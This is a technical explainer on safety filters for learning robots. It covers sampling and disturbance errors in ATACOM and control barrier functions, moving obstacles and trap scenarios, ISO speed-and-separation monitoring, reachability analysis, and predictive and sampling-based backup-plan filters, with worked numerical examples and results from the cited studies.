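The Robohub article describes this accumulation and the remedy, a proportional correction that became ATACOM's contraction term. Here it moves the point inwards at $\lambda(r - 1)$. The deviation $e$ settles where the correction in one step, $\lambda\,\Delta t\,e$, cancels the new error of about $v^2\Delta t^2/2r$:

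$$e \approx \frac{v^2\,\Delta t}{2\lambda r} .$$

With $\lambda = 10$ per second, this gives 1 mm, so the radius settles near 1.001 m.

| Steps per second | Error of the first step (mm) | Radius after 20 s, uncorrected (m) | Settled radius with $\lambda = 10$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.183 | 1.0010 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.095 | 1.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1.010 | 1.00005 |

Halving the sampling interval cuts the error of each step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total drift over a given time falls by about half. The value at which the error settles also halves.

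A higher gain also reduces the settled error, but only up to a limit. At 50 steps a second, a gain of 50 removes the whole deviation in one step. With a gain above 100, the correction overshoots by more than the original deviation, and the point jumps back and forth across the circle, landing farther from it each time.

The Robohub article argues that the remaining violation is not a major issue on real robots, which already have noisy measurements and imperfect motors. This is reasonable for slow motion, since few robots follow a path to within a millimetre. But the error grows with the square of the speed, and at 5 m/s the same point would settle about 2.5 cm outside the circle.

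Whether the drift is dangerous also depends on which side of the circle is safe. Each tangential step moves the point outward, which is away from danger if the circle is the edge of an obstacle, but into the wall if the circle is a wall around the robot.

### Violations between samples

The contraction term acts only after the robot has left the surface. A filter can instead demand a small inward speed in advance, and Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculated how much is enough. Let $\eta$ be an upper bound on the second derivative of $k$ over all states and commands possible during the step, or zero if that derivative is never positive. In the notation used here, their condition is

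$$\dot k(s_t) \le -\frac{1-\rho}{\Delta t}\,k(s_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\Delta t , \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1 .$$

The first term on the right corresponds to the discrete barrier condition, where $\rho$ is the share of the distance to the boundary that must remain after the step. The second is a margin for the motion during the hold. At a time $\tau$ into the step, the constraint function is then at most

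$$\left(1 - (1-\rho)\frac{\tau}{\Delta t}\right) k(s_t) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\tau\,(\Delta t - \tau) .$$

If the robot starts the step in a safe state, neither term is positive at any $\tau$ between 0 and $\Delta t$, so the constraint holds throughout the interval as well as at its end.

For the point inside a circular wall, $\eta$ is about 1 m/s², and the margin requires an inward speed of 1 cm/s at the wall. The contraction term produces the same speed only once the point has settled at 1.001 m, which is a 1 mm violation.

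Checking only the predicted next state has the opposite weakness, because the path between two safe states may be unsafe. At 1 m/s and 50 steps a second, a robot travels 2 cm per step, so a 1 cm panel can lie between two consecutive states that both satisfy the constraint. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) addresses this with *zero-order* control barrier functions, which cover the time between samples, and extends them to uncertain dynamics and moving obstacles. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the error within each sampling interval for groups of robots, including groups with hostile members.

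A filter can also pass an unsafe held command in states where no command immediately affects the barrier. The two-wheeled robot is in such a state when it drives parallel to a wall. Suppose it is moving at 1 m/s, exactly at the minimum permitted distance. The filter then passes a command to turn towards the wall at 5 radians per second. After 20 ms, the robot is 1 mm too close and angled towards the wall, and the filter suddenly makes it reverse. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes the resulting rapid switching, or *chattering*, and tests three remedies in simulation and on real quadrotors. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barriers so that the command always immediately affects at least one of them, and calculates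 how long the sampling interval may be.

### The price of a margin

Breeden and colleagues measure how conservative a margin is in two ways. The *controller margin* is the amount by which it tightens the condition on the command, which is 1 cm/s in the circle example. The *physical margin* is the depth of the strip of safe states along the boundary that the condition may keep the robot from entering. This strip is 5 mm deep with a barrier constant of 2 per second. It shrinks to 0.2 mm with $\rho = 0$, which lets the robot cover its whole distance to the boundary in one step, but the robot has to slow down far more abruptly.

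A cruder bound on the motion during the hold makes both margins larger. Earlier methods multiplied the largest possible movement in one step by the steepest possible change in the safety condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that their controller margin is less than half the size of the earlier one when both methods use bounds that are valid over the whole safe set. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, each vehicle completed tasks under their conditions that it could not complete under the older condition.

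Margins can also conflict with one another. A robot 60 cm wide can pass through an 80 cm doorway with a 5 cm margin on each side, but not with a margin of more than 10 cm. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) show a similar conflict between safety and a deadline in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*. They extend the second-derivative margin to commands that affect the distance to an obstacle only indirectly, such as acceleration and turning rate. In their simulation, a wheeled robot had 5 seconds to get past a round obstacle and reach a target area behind it, with only ten control steps a second.

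The experiment used four starting directions. The standard filter let the robot cut through the edge of the obstacle when the robot started out pointing straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees to the side. The filter with the margin prevented this, but in all four cases it at some point left the robot with no permitted command, because the safety condition was too strict for the two directions nearest the obstacle and the deadline was too strict for the other two.

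A relaxed version succeeded in all four cases. Normally, the condition requires a certain share of the barrier's value to remain after each step. When no command can meet that requirement, the relaxed version lets the share fall towards zero but keeps the allowance for motion during the hold, so it is less cautious but still ensures safety. However, Liu, Xiao and Belta do not prove that a permitted command always exists under the relaxed condition. They also estimate the bound on the second derivative from a few points in each interval, which makes the theorem's guarantee less certain in the implementation.

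### Bounded disturbances and bounded violations

Shorter intervals don't help if the robot fails to do what the program commands. Liu and colleagues represent model errors and outside forces in ATACOM by a disturbance $\varepsilon$ added to the equations of motion:

$$\dot s = F(s) + G(s)\,a + \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert \varepsilon \rVert < \omega .$$

Let $J_{\max}$ be the largest size of the constraint's derivatives $J_k$. Their theorem then states that every trajectory starting in the region $\Omega$ approaches a band around the constraint surface in which

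$$\lVert c \rVert \le \frac{J_{\max}\,\omega}{\lambda} .$$

The proof again uses $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c\rVert^2$. The contraction term reduces $V$ at the rate $\lambda\lVert c\rVert^2$, while the disturbance raises it at a rate of at most $J_{\max}\,\omega\,\lVert c\rVert$. Outside the band, the contraction term is larger, so a robot that starts on the surface stays within the band.

For a constraint on distance, $J_{\max}$ is 1. If the robot's velocity can be off by up to 0.05 m/s and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the violation stays below 5 mm. This is weaker than a guarantee of no violation. It may be enough for the foam-cored mallet, but a blade could cut something within those 5 mm.

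A margin can prevent the bounded violation. If the engineer moves the limit back by 5 mm and enforces $k(s) + 0.005 \le 0$, a robot that violates the stricter limit by less than 5 mm still satisfies the original one. The theorem's assumptions must then hold for the stricter constraint, including the assumption that a command exists within the motors' range. The engineer also has to know $\omega$, and has to add the sampling error separately because the theorem assumes continuous control.

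Measurement errors need a further allowance, and so do errors in a learned distance. An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can cause much larger errors. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) presents a sampled-data safety filter for this case.

### An arm that overestimates its speed

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model on the simulated air hockey arm by giving ATACOM a maximum joint velocity between 50% and 150% of the true limit. For each setting, they trained five policies for 3 million steps each and evaluated each one on 1,000 episodes. They also recorded the share of training episodes in which the arm violated at least one constraint.

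Performance improved as the assumed velocity rose, because the arm hit the puck harder and scored in fewer steps. But assumed velocities above 100% generally led to more violations than those below. With the accurate model, the arm violated a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes.

Overestimating a joint's speed limit is dangerous because the arm cannot carry out some of the resulting commands. Suppose two joints move the mallet towards the table's edge at $0.4\,\dot q_1 + 0.3\,\dot q_2$ metres per second, and each joint can turn at no more than 1 radian per second. A program that uses a limit of 1.5 may command $(0.9, -1.2)$, so that the second joint cancels the first joint's motion towards the edge. The tracking controller cuts the second value to $-1.0$, and the mallet approaches the edge at 6 cm/s. If the mallet is already at the edge, it violates the constraint by 1.2 mm in a single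 control step.

A program that assumes too low a speed limit wastes some of the arm's speed, but the arm can carry out its commands. The unused speed also helps with the gap in ATACOM's theorem described earlier, where a permitted policy output became a command of 1.12 times the limit on one axis. If the program assumes 80% of the true limit, the same command is 0.90 times the true limit. If it assumes 90%, the command is still slightly too high, although Liu and colleagues say that an underestimated model always produces feasible commands.

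Liu and colleagues attribute the violations under the accurate model mainly to the control frequency of 50 steps a second and to tracking error. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them. Repeating it at 100 steps a second might have done so. They don't state how large these violations were. A violation rate of 0.1% is low for a simulation, but at that rate, about three of the 3,000 attempts in the real-robot experiment would include a violation. The experiment varied only the assumed speed limit, so it does not show how well ATACOM works with other model errors, such as a joint that responds late.

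### Learning the model while the robot moves

When a robot learns its model during operation, the sampling rate also determines how quickly the model error shrinks. The method by Capone and colleagues therefore needs a margin that covers both sampling and model errors. Its filter enforces a slightly stricter condition than the barrier condition, which leaves the robot some distance to collect data. In their analysis, the required sampling rate depends on the size of this margin, the model's uncertainty, the measurement noise and how fast the robot can move.

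The tests consisted of 100 simulations from random safe starting states at each of several sampling rates, for a car following another vehicle and for a quadrotor. At low rates, some runs ended in a violation because the program had collected too little data in time. Choosing informative commands led to fewer failures than choosing random ones.

The two runs shown in detail were safe, but they used 100,000 samples a second, a hundred times the rate of the air hockey arm's torque controller. Even at that rate, the filter often had no solution during the first 6 seconds of the car's run and the first 2 seconds of the quadrotor's. The simulated quadrotor was also allowed a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, which is about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is m/s². The simulations show that the method can recover from a very poor model, but not that it can do so at the sampling rates and motor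 limits of a real quadrotor.

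## Moving obstacles, people and opponents

A safety margin of a few millimetres or centimetres is often enough to cover model errors and outside forces. But a person can walk a metre in less than a second, so a margin that covers everything people might do would leave most robots with no room to work. A robot can run out of safe actions even when it knows where everything is and carries out every command exactly.

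### Obstacle motion as drift

Liu and colleagues split the state into two parts, $s = (q, z)$. The controlled state $q$ contains what the robot's commands act on directly, such as the robot's position. The uncontrolled state $z$ contains everything else the constraint depends on. ATACOM needs equations of motion only for $q$. For $z$ it needs the current velocity $\dot z$. This helps when $z$ includes a person, because nobody has reliable equations for how people move.

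Take a robot that sets its own velocity and must stay at least $\eta$ away from an obstacle, so that $k = \eta - \lVert q - z\rVert$. If $n$ is the unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the robot, the constraint function changes at the rate

$$\dot k = -\,n^{\top}\dot q + n^{\top}\dot z .$$

The second term is the speed at which the obstacle approaches. It enters ATACOM's equation as constraint drift, just like the conveyor belt that carried a robot towards a boundary. At the minimum distance, the robot must back away at least as fast as the obstacle approaches:

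$$n^{\top}\dot q \ge n^{\top}\dot z .$$

Only the part of the obstacle's velocity directed at the robot reduces the distance between them. An obstacle moving at 1.5 m/s, at 60 degrees to the line between it and the robot, approaches at 0.75 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can back away at that speed, but not at the 1.5 m/s needed if the same obstacle comes straight at it.

The robot may still be able to step aside if it starts early enough. Suppose the obstacle keeps a straight course at 1.5 m/s and the minimum distance is 0.5 m. The robot can avoid a violation if it moves in the best direction and starts when the obstacle is at least 0.75 m away. Between 0.5 and 0.75 m, the constraint still holds but a violation is unavoidable. ATACOM's drift compensation pushes the robot straight back along $n$, where the faster obstacle overtakes it, so any sidestep has to come from the policy.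 If the obstacle steers towards the robot, a sidestep only delays the violation.

Inertia widens the zone of unavoidable violations, and an approaching obstacle widens it further. The robot in the wall example needed 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the wall were an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s, the robot would have to stop and then reverse until it was retreating at 1 m/s, and the gap would shrink by 1 m in the meantime. The robot would also need free space behind it. Derajić notes that, for mobile robots in general, a state can be unsafe even at a considerable distance from a moving obstacle, because safety depends on the relative motion as well as the braking distance.

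Speed does not help when obstacles surround the robot. Suppose three obstacles stand at the minimum distance, evenly spaced around the robot, and each approaches it at a speed $v > 0$. The robot's velocity must satisfy $n_i^{\top}\dot q \ge v$ for all three, where $n_i$ is the unit vector from obstacle $i$ to the robot. These unit vectors add up to zero, so adding the three conditions gives $0 \ge 3v$. This contradicts $v > 0$, so no velocity satisfies all three conditions, however slowly the obstacles approach.

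### The prey and the corridor

In the Robohub article, the prey has already lost before the predators surround it, because they plan further ahead than a step-level check does. The predators can leave the prey a safe move at every step while steering it into a trap.

The same thing can happen without any strategy, as in the following example. A robot stands at $x = 0$ in a narrow corridor. It can move at up to 1 m/s, change its velocity instantly, and must stay at least 0.5 m from two obstacles, one on each side. Both obstacles start 2 m away and close in at 0.25 m/s, whatever the robot does. The robot can leave for good through an exit at $x = 1$ m.

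After $t$ seconds, the obstacle on the exit's side is at $2 - 0.25t$. The robot can use the exit only while this obstacle is at least 0.5 m beyond it, so only until $t = 2$. Reaching the exit takes one second, so the robot must leave by $t = 1$. If it stays where it is, both obstacles remain at least 0.5 m away until $t = 6$, so every step-level check passes from $t = 1$ to $t = 6$ even though the violation can no longer be prevented.

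| Time (s) | Positions that satisfy the constraint (m) | Positions from which the robot can still escape (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.0 to 1.5 |
| 1 | −1.25 to 1.25 | 0 to 1.25 |
| 1.5 | −1.125 to 1.125 | 0.5 to 1.125 |
| 2 | −1.0 to 1.0 | 1.0 only |
| 4 | −0.5 to 0.5 | none |
| 6 | 0 only | none |

A barrier filter that uses the two distances does little better. It lets each distance shrink no faster than $\alpha$ times its remaining margin, and a command can meet both limits only while the margins add up to at least $0.5/\alpha$ metres. With $\alpha = 5$ per second, the filter has no permitted command left at 5.8 seconds, which is nearly five seconds too late.

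Lowering $\alpha$ makes the filter detect the conflict earlier. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it has no allowed commands left at exactly 1 second, when the robot has to leave. But the filter also limits how fast the robot can approach the obstacle, and the only way out is in that direction. At this setting, the robot can initially move towards the exit at no more than 5 cm/s, so even a policy that heads there immediately can't reach it.

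A suitable constraint would compare the time the robot needs to reach the exit with the time that remains:

$$|1 - x| \le 2 - t .$$

A filter that enforces this condition together with the distance limits lets the robot wait for one second and then sends it to the exit. The filter still checks one step at a time, but the engineer has put a prediction of the obstacles' motion into the constraint.

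The guarantee depends on that prediction being correct. If the engineer knows only that the obstacles never exceed 0.5 m/s, the exit might close after one second, so the robot has to leave at once. If the obstacles could move any faster, the robot would have no guaranteed escape even at the start. Worst-case reachability analysis extends this calculation to more complicated robots and to obstacles that actively work against them.

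A policy might also learn to leave early, since ATACOM allows this but doesn't require it. Liu and colleagues suggest that algorithms that limit a cumulative cost could deal with robots getting trapped between moving objects. This could make trapping rarer, but a limit on the average cost would not restore a guarantee for every trajectory.

### Two, six and ten moving obstacles

Liu and colleagues' simulated robot safely reached its target in 90% of runs among ten obstacles as fast as itself. ATACOM adjusted the commands of a hand-written policy that always pulls the robot straight towards a randomly placed target. The experiment used two, six or ten obstacles, with a top speed of 50%, 100% or 150% of the robot's. The obstacles either travelled in circles around their starting points or moved randomly.

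The experiments also varied the information ATACOM received about the obstacles' velocities. One version received the exact velocities, another estimated them from the change between noisy position readings, and a third treated the obstacles as stationary at every step. Each setting had 1,000 episodes. The table gives the success rates for obstacles on circular paths.

| Obstacles' top speed | Number of obstacles | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | Motion ignored |
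|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the robot's | 2 | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| | 6 | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| | 10 | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| | 6 | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| | 10 | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 2 | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| | 6 | 93% | 71% | 38% |
| | 10 | 87% | 58% | 24% |

An episode counted as a success only if the robot reached the target within the time limit without a collision, so in some of the failures the robot may only have been too slow. With 1,000 episodes, chance shifts a rate of 87% by only about two percentage points either way.

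The column for exact velocities fits the theory well. Failures appear where obstacles can outrun the robot or where there are many of them. Liu and colleagues attribute failures at the highest speed to drift that the robot cannot fully cancel, and those at equal speeds to conflicting constraints. With slower obstacles, the rates round to 100% even with ten of them. The theory does not rule out a trap like the corridor, but these obstacles circled in an open area, which made traps unlikely.

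Poor velocity information did more damage than either of these causes. With ten fast obstacles, estimating the velocities instead of knowing them lowered performance by 29 percentage points, and ignoring them lowered it by 63. Velocity estimates from position readings are very sensitive to noise. The position noise had a standard deviation of 0.03 units, so subtracting successive readings at 100 readings a second gives a velocity error of about 4.2 units per second. Smoothing reduces the error but delays the estimate, so the robot detects an obstacle's turn late. Liu and colleagues recommend an accurate velocity observer, a program that estimates velocity from sensor readings.

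The robot succeeded more often when obstacles moved randomly than when they followed circular paths. With ten fast obstacles, the success rates were 96%, 80% and 46% for random motion and 87%, 58% and 24% for circular paths, possibly because an obstacle that keeps changing direction rarely moves toward the robot for long. None of the obstacles pursued the robot, so the experiment provides little evidence about opponents. The tested policy also never plans ahead, whereas a learned policy might avoid crowded areas.

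### Another robot and a person

The 2022 study of the TIAGo++ robot, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, includes two simulated tasks with moving obstacles. In the navigation task, TIAGo had to drive to random goals in a room where another robot, a Fetch, drove to its own goals and did not react to TIAGo. TIAGo's policy controlled its forward speed and turning rate. With ATACOM, TIAGo stopped closer to its goals and had significantly fewer collisions than with the comparison methods.

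Dalal and colleagues' safety layer did much worse in this task than around a fixed table or shelf. According to the study, the layer intervenes so late that it would need a wider safety threshold around a moving obstacle, which would hamper the task. The layer's original model also does not cover a robot that stands still while another drives at it.

In the navigation task, the hand-written controller that had often got stuck at the shelf, again combined with ATACOM, outperformed the learned policy. A moving obstacle can make a task easier as well as more dangerous. When the Fetch blocked the direct route, it soon moved out of the way, so a robot that could not plan a detour only had to wait.

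In the other task, the robot had to carry a cup to a target without tipping it while a person worked at the same table. The researchers used motion-capture cameras to record about 18,000 data points of a person moving around near the table, without taking a robot into account, and played the movements back in the simulator. A learned distance function, like the one for the shelf, tracked the person's body as its pose changed.

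The simulated robot collided an average of 9.2 times over 2 million training steps, with a standard deviation of 8.1 between training runs. That is very few for a robot learning by trial and error, but a robot trained the same way beside a real person might have hit that person about nine times. In a final test of 10,000 steps, the simulated robot spilled the cup in about four episodes. The researchers did not run other methods on this task, so there is no other collision count to compare with.

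They then tested the trained policy on the physical robot, with ATACOM active and granulated sugar in the cup instead of water. In each of 25 trials, a person looked at a phone and reached for an object while the robot delivered the cup. There were no collisions, and the robot spilled nothing in 96% of the trials. The closest approach averaged 18.5 cm. As with the shelf, 25 trials are too few to establish that the policy is safe.

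The person was unpredictable but not hostile, and the robot used motion-capture cameras to track every part of their body. The study notes that a real person would probably try to avoid the robot to some extent. That would usually help, though a person and a robot that both try to give way can step into each other's path.

### A backup policy trained to dodge

Kiemel and Kröger guaranteed joint limits in 2020 and named moving obstacles as future work. Their follow-up used braking as a fallback, so the robot carried out an action only if it could still brake afterwards without hitting anything. This works among fixed obstacles, but not if something is moving towards the arm.

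In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) replace braking with a *backup policy* trained by reinforcement learning to evade obstacles. Its reward increases, up to a threshold, with the robot's distance from moving and fixed obstacles and with the distance between the robot's own parts. Training starts from random obstacle arrangements and random joint positions, speeds and accelerations, because the robot may need to dodge at any point in its work. The researchers then leave the backup policy unchanged while the robot learns other tasks.

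At each decision step, the program

1. draws an action from the task policy;
2. simulates that action, followed by $N$ steps of the backup policy;
3. carries out the action if the simulation contains no collision, and otherwise carries out the backup policy's action.

The replacement action comes from the escape route that the program simulated when it last accepted an action. The robot therefore avoids collisions if the simulation matches reality and the program finds a new collision-free escape route at least once every $N+1$ steps.

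Kiemel and colleagues analyse three ways this can fail. The robot may start in a state from which the backup policy cannot escape. The simulation may be too short to include the collision. The obstacles may also behave randomly, so that a real obstacle moves differently from the simulated one.

In the corridor, the simulation may have to cover almost five seconds, because the robot can still avoid a violation for that long just after it has missed its chance to leave. A two-second simulation would not detect the problem until about $t = 4$, but a longer one takes more computing time. The alternative is to require every escape route to end in what Kiemel and colleagues call a safe goal state, from which the program has a known safe continuation. The far side of the exit would be such a state, and so would an arm at rest, provided that nothing moves in that part of the room.

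Some environments have no permanently safe state. In one test, balls fly at the robot arm. Each time one misses, a new one arrives from a random direction, which no simulation can predict. For such cases, the researchers train a *risk network* to estimate the probability of a collision. They run many simulations, each starting with a random state and action and then following the backup policy. They label each run 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and train the network to predict the label.

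The program then uses the backup policy whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases the average time between collisions but gives the robot less freedom to learn its task. The network is much faster than a simulation, and its computing time doesn't grow with $N$. However, the network's errors are another cause of collisions.

Kiemel and colleagues trained an arm to reach for targets and to play a form of basketball in three environments, one of which included a person. They report that the collision risk stayed low and that the method ran in real time on a physical robot. Simulation gave the best results when the obstacles moved predictably.

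Their approach addresses a weakness they identify in an earlier method by Pham and colleagues, which avoids moving obstacles by solving a quadratic program at each step. That program lacks recursive feasibility because its constraints can conflict. The backup policy gives the robot a tested way out of each state it enters, but the guarantee is conditional because the method does not prove that another way out will exist when the current one ends. If obstacles move randomly, the method can give only a probability of safety.

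### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories use a per-step rule that accounts for what may happen later. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its current safety standard for complete industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, in February 2025. This second edition has sections on collaborative applications and minimum distances (ISO, 2025). According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the standard incorporates an earlier specification and covers three types of collaboration between people and robots: hand-guided control, power and force limiting, and *speed and separation monitoring*.

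Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move only while it is far enough from any person to stop in time. The formula for this distance comes from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, the 2016 specification known as ISO/TS 15066:

$$S = \int_{0}^{T_R+T_S} v_H\,dt \;+\; \int_{0}^{T_R} v_R\,dt \;+\; \int_{T_R}^{T_R+T_S} v_S\,dt \;+\; C + Z_S + Z_R .$$

Time is measured from the present moment. The robot system needs $T_R$ seconds to react to the person and another $T_S$ seconds to stop. The first integral is the distance the person moves towards the robot during those $T_R + T_S$ seconds. The other two are the distances the robot moves towards the person while it reacts and while it brakes. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that gets close before the sensors detect it, and $Z_S$ and $Z_R$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

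A person's future speed is unknown, so an engineer has to assume one. ISO 13855, the general standard for how far protective devices must be from machinery, uses fixed values. According to the trade publication Drives and Controls, the 2024 edition uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and hand movements.

Suppose the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, and brakes equally hard at every speed. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s and combined allowances of 15 cm, the required distances are as follows.

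| Robot's speed (m/s) | Person's movement (m) | Robot's movement (m) | Allowances (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The person's movement accounts for most of the distance in every row. A robot that slows down may therefore come closer, mainly because stopping sooner gives the person less time to approach.

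An engineer can write the rule as a constraint function, $k = S - d$, where $d$ is the current distance, and check it at every control step. It resembles the stopping-point condition from the wall example, with the person's movement added. The check uses only present measurements, but it relies on assumptions about how fast the person will move, how quickly the system will react and how well the brakes will work over the next 0.4 seconds. If somebody runs at 3 m/s, the robot in the first row needs 1.60 m instead of 1.04 m, and the check does not detect that the assumed speed is wrong.

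The rule avoids the predator problem because it is weaker than ATACOM's distance constraint. It requires the robot to be standing still by the time a person can reach it, but not to keep away from people indefinitely. A person touching a stopped robot does not violate the rule, so the robot can always comply by stopping and staying stopped, even when several people close in from all sides.

This works only if a stopped robot is harmless. A quadrotor can't stop in the air by switching off its motors, and a car that halts on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. Even an arm can hurt somebody after it stops if it has trapped their hand against a table. IBF Solutions calls this quasi-static contact, where the body part is clamped and can't move away, and distinguishes it from a brief push. The distinction is part of power and force limiting, which permits contact but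 aims to prevent injury. A robot that hands over a cup at 18.5 cm, as TIAGo did, would probably need power and force limiting, because the rule in this example would not let it move at all at that distance.

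## Methods that check the future before acting

Speed and separation monitoring needs only one formula because stopping is always safe. When a robot has no such fallback, a program has to establish that a safe continuation exists. It can calculate this in advance for every state, search for a continuation while the robot moves, or learn from experience which states lead to violations.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

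Reachability analysis gives each state a value $V(s)$, the highest value that the constraint function will reach if the robot acts as well as possible from now on:

$$V(s_0) = \min_{a_0, a_1, \dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; k(s_t) .$$

A state is feasible exactly when $V(s) \le 0$. If $V(s)$ is positive, it measures the smallest violation that the robot can still achieve. The highest value occurs either now or later, so $V$ satisfies a recursion:

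$$V(s) = \max\Big\{k(s),\; \min_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\} .$$

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

A program can solve the recursion by starting with $V_0 = k$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After $n$ rounds, $V_n$ covers the next $n$ steps. For example, suppose the robot is at 0.9 m and moving at 1 m/s toward a wall at 1.0 m. Its best response is full braking at 2 m/s². With 20 ms steps, the values are as follows.

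| Steps covered | Highest position under full braking (m) | $V_n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.920 | −0.080 |
| 5 | 0.990 | −0.010 |
| 6 | 1.006 | +0.006 |
| 10 | 1.060 | +0.060 |
| 25 or more | 1.150 | +0.150 |

The value turns positive once the calculation covers six steps, and it stops changing at 25, when the robot has come to rest. For this robot, the final result has a simple form:

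$$V(x, v) = x - 1 + \frac{v^2}{4} \quad \text{if } v > 0, \qquad V(x,v) = x - 1 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

A filter can use $V$ to allow every action that leads to a state with a value of at most zero. At 0.74 m and 1 m/s, $V$ is −0.01, and the filter allows any deceleration of at least 0.99 m/s². No safe filter can allow more actions, because braking any more gently would make a violation unavoidable.

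To allow for an opponent or a disturbance $b$, the recursion assumes the worst response to each action:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{k(s),\; \min_{a} \max_{b} V\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\} .$$

For example, if a gust can push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.4 m/s², the robot can rely on only 1.6 m/s² of braking, and $V$ becomes $x - 1 + v^2/3.2$. At 0.74 m and 1 m/s, $V$ rises from −0.01 to 0.05, so the state is no longer feasible.

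The order of the minimum and the maximum determines who responds to whom. Here the opponent sees the robot's current action before responding. If the robot can dodge left or right and the opponent can block whichever side it picks, the robot loses. In the reverse order, the robot would see the block first and dodge the other way.

The recursion would also find the deadline in the corridor example by itself if the state included both obstacles' positions. But with 100 values per variable, each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100. The wall example needs 10,000 points, and a robot moving in a plane, with two position and two velocity variables, needs 100 million. Six variables give $10^{12}$ points, or four terabytes at four bytes each. The seven-joint arm has 14 variables even without the puck, which gives $10^{28}$ points.

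*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto et al., 2026) uses a reachability calculation as a reference for a planar robot with four state variables. For quadrotors with 12 state variables, it relies on simulating possible escape manoeuvres from the current state.

### Keeping an escape plan

At every control step, a *predictive filter* predicts the state after the proposed action and searches for a backup plan from there. The plan is a sequence of $H$ commands that satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in a *terminal set*, a control-invariant set of safe states, such as those in which the robot stands still in front of the wall. If the filter finds a plan, it passes the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the next command of the stored plan.

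Suppose the robot is at 0.74 m, moving at 1 m/s, and the policy's next action is to coast. After 20 ms the robot would be at 0.76 m, and full braking from there would stop it at 1.01 m, past the wall. The filter therefore rejects the action and uses the plan from the previous step, full braking from 0.74 m, which stops the robot at 0.99 m.

*Model predictive shielding* takes its plans from a fixed backup policy, so the program only has to simulate that policy. Kiemel and colleagues' trained dodging policy also serves as a backup policy. Such a shield needs little computation but brakes harder than necessary. In the example it decelerates at the full 2 m/s², although 0.99 m/s² would be enough for this step. A filter that optimises the action together with the plan can find the gentler command.

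The horizon has to be long enough for the robot to reach the terminal set. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 25 steps to stop. If the filter looks only ten steps ahead and has no terminal condition, it lets the robot continue at this speed until 0.84 m, and the robot hits the wall at 0.6 m/s despite full braking. If the filter also requires the robot to be standing still at the end of the ten steps, the robot is safe but can never exceed about 0.4 m/s.

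### Searching for a plan by sampling

Optimisation programs can struggle to find a plan when the constraint function has kinks or jumps, or when there are safe routes on both sides of an obstacle. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) instead simulate hundreds of random plans. Their filter allows the proposed action if at least one plan is safe.

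The robot provably remains safe at all later steps if every sampled plan ends in the terminal set, the model is exact, and the filter finds a plan for the policy's first action. The number of samples affects how often the filter overrides a harmless action, but not this guarantee, because a failed search leaves the stored plan intact.

Park and colleagues' probabilistic result concerns these unnecessary interventions. With

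$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right)$$

samples, an intervention means, with confidence $1-\beta$, that a newly drawn plan would have at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being safe. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, this requires 757 samples. The bound is generous: if one plan in ten were safe, 350 draws would already miss them all with a probability of less than $10^{-16}$. It also depends on where the program looks. A narrow gap between two obstacles may be safe and still have almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

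The filter therefore starts with 12 candidate plans and moves them towards safer trajectories while pushing them apart so that they cover different routes. It then samples around these plans. In a simulated field of obstacles, this version reached the goal, while a version that sampled around a single route got stuck.

Park and colleagues also tested both versions on a grid of positions at a fixed speed and heading. With 757 samples, the filter intervened at 4,672 positions when it covered several routes and at 5,730 when it covered one. Using ten times as many samples reduced these counts by only 2 to 3%, so covering several routes reduced interventions far more than adding samples did.

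They then applied the filter to simulated vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights, where a learned policy set each vehicle's acceleration. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. No collisions occurred with the filter, which intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. With five vehicles, more than half of those cases would have ended without a collision anyway.

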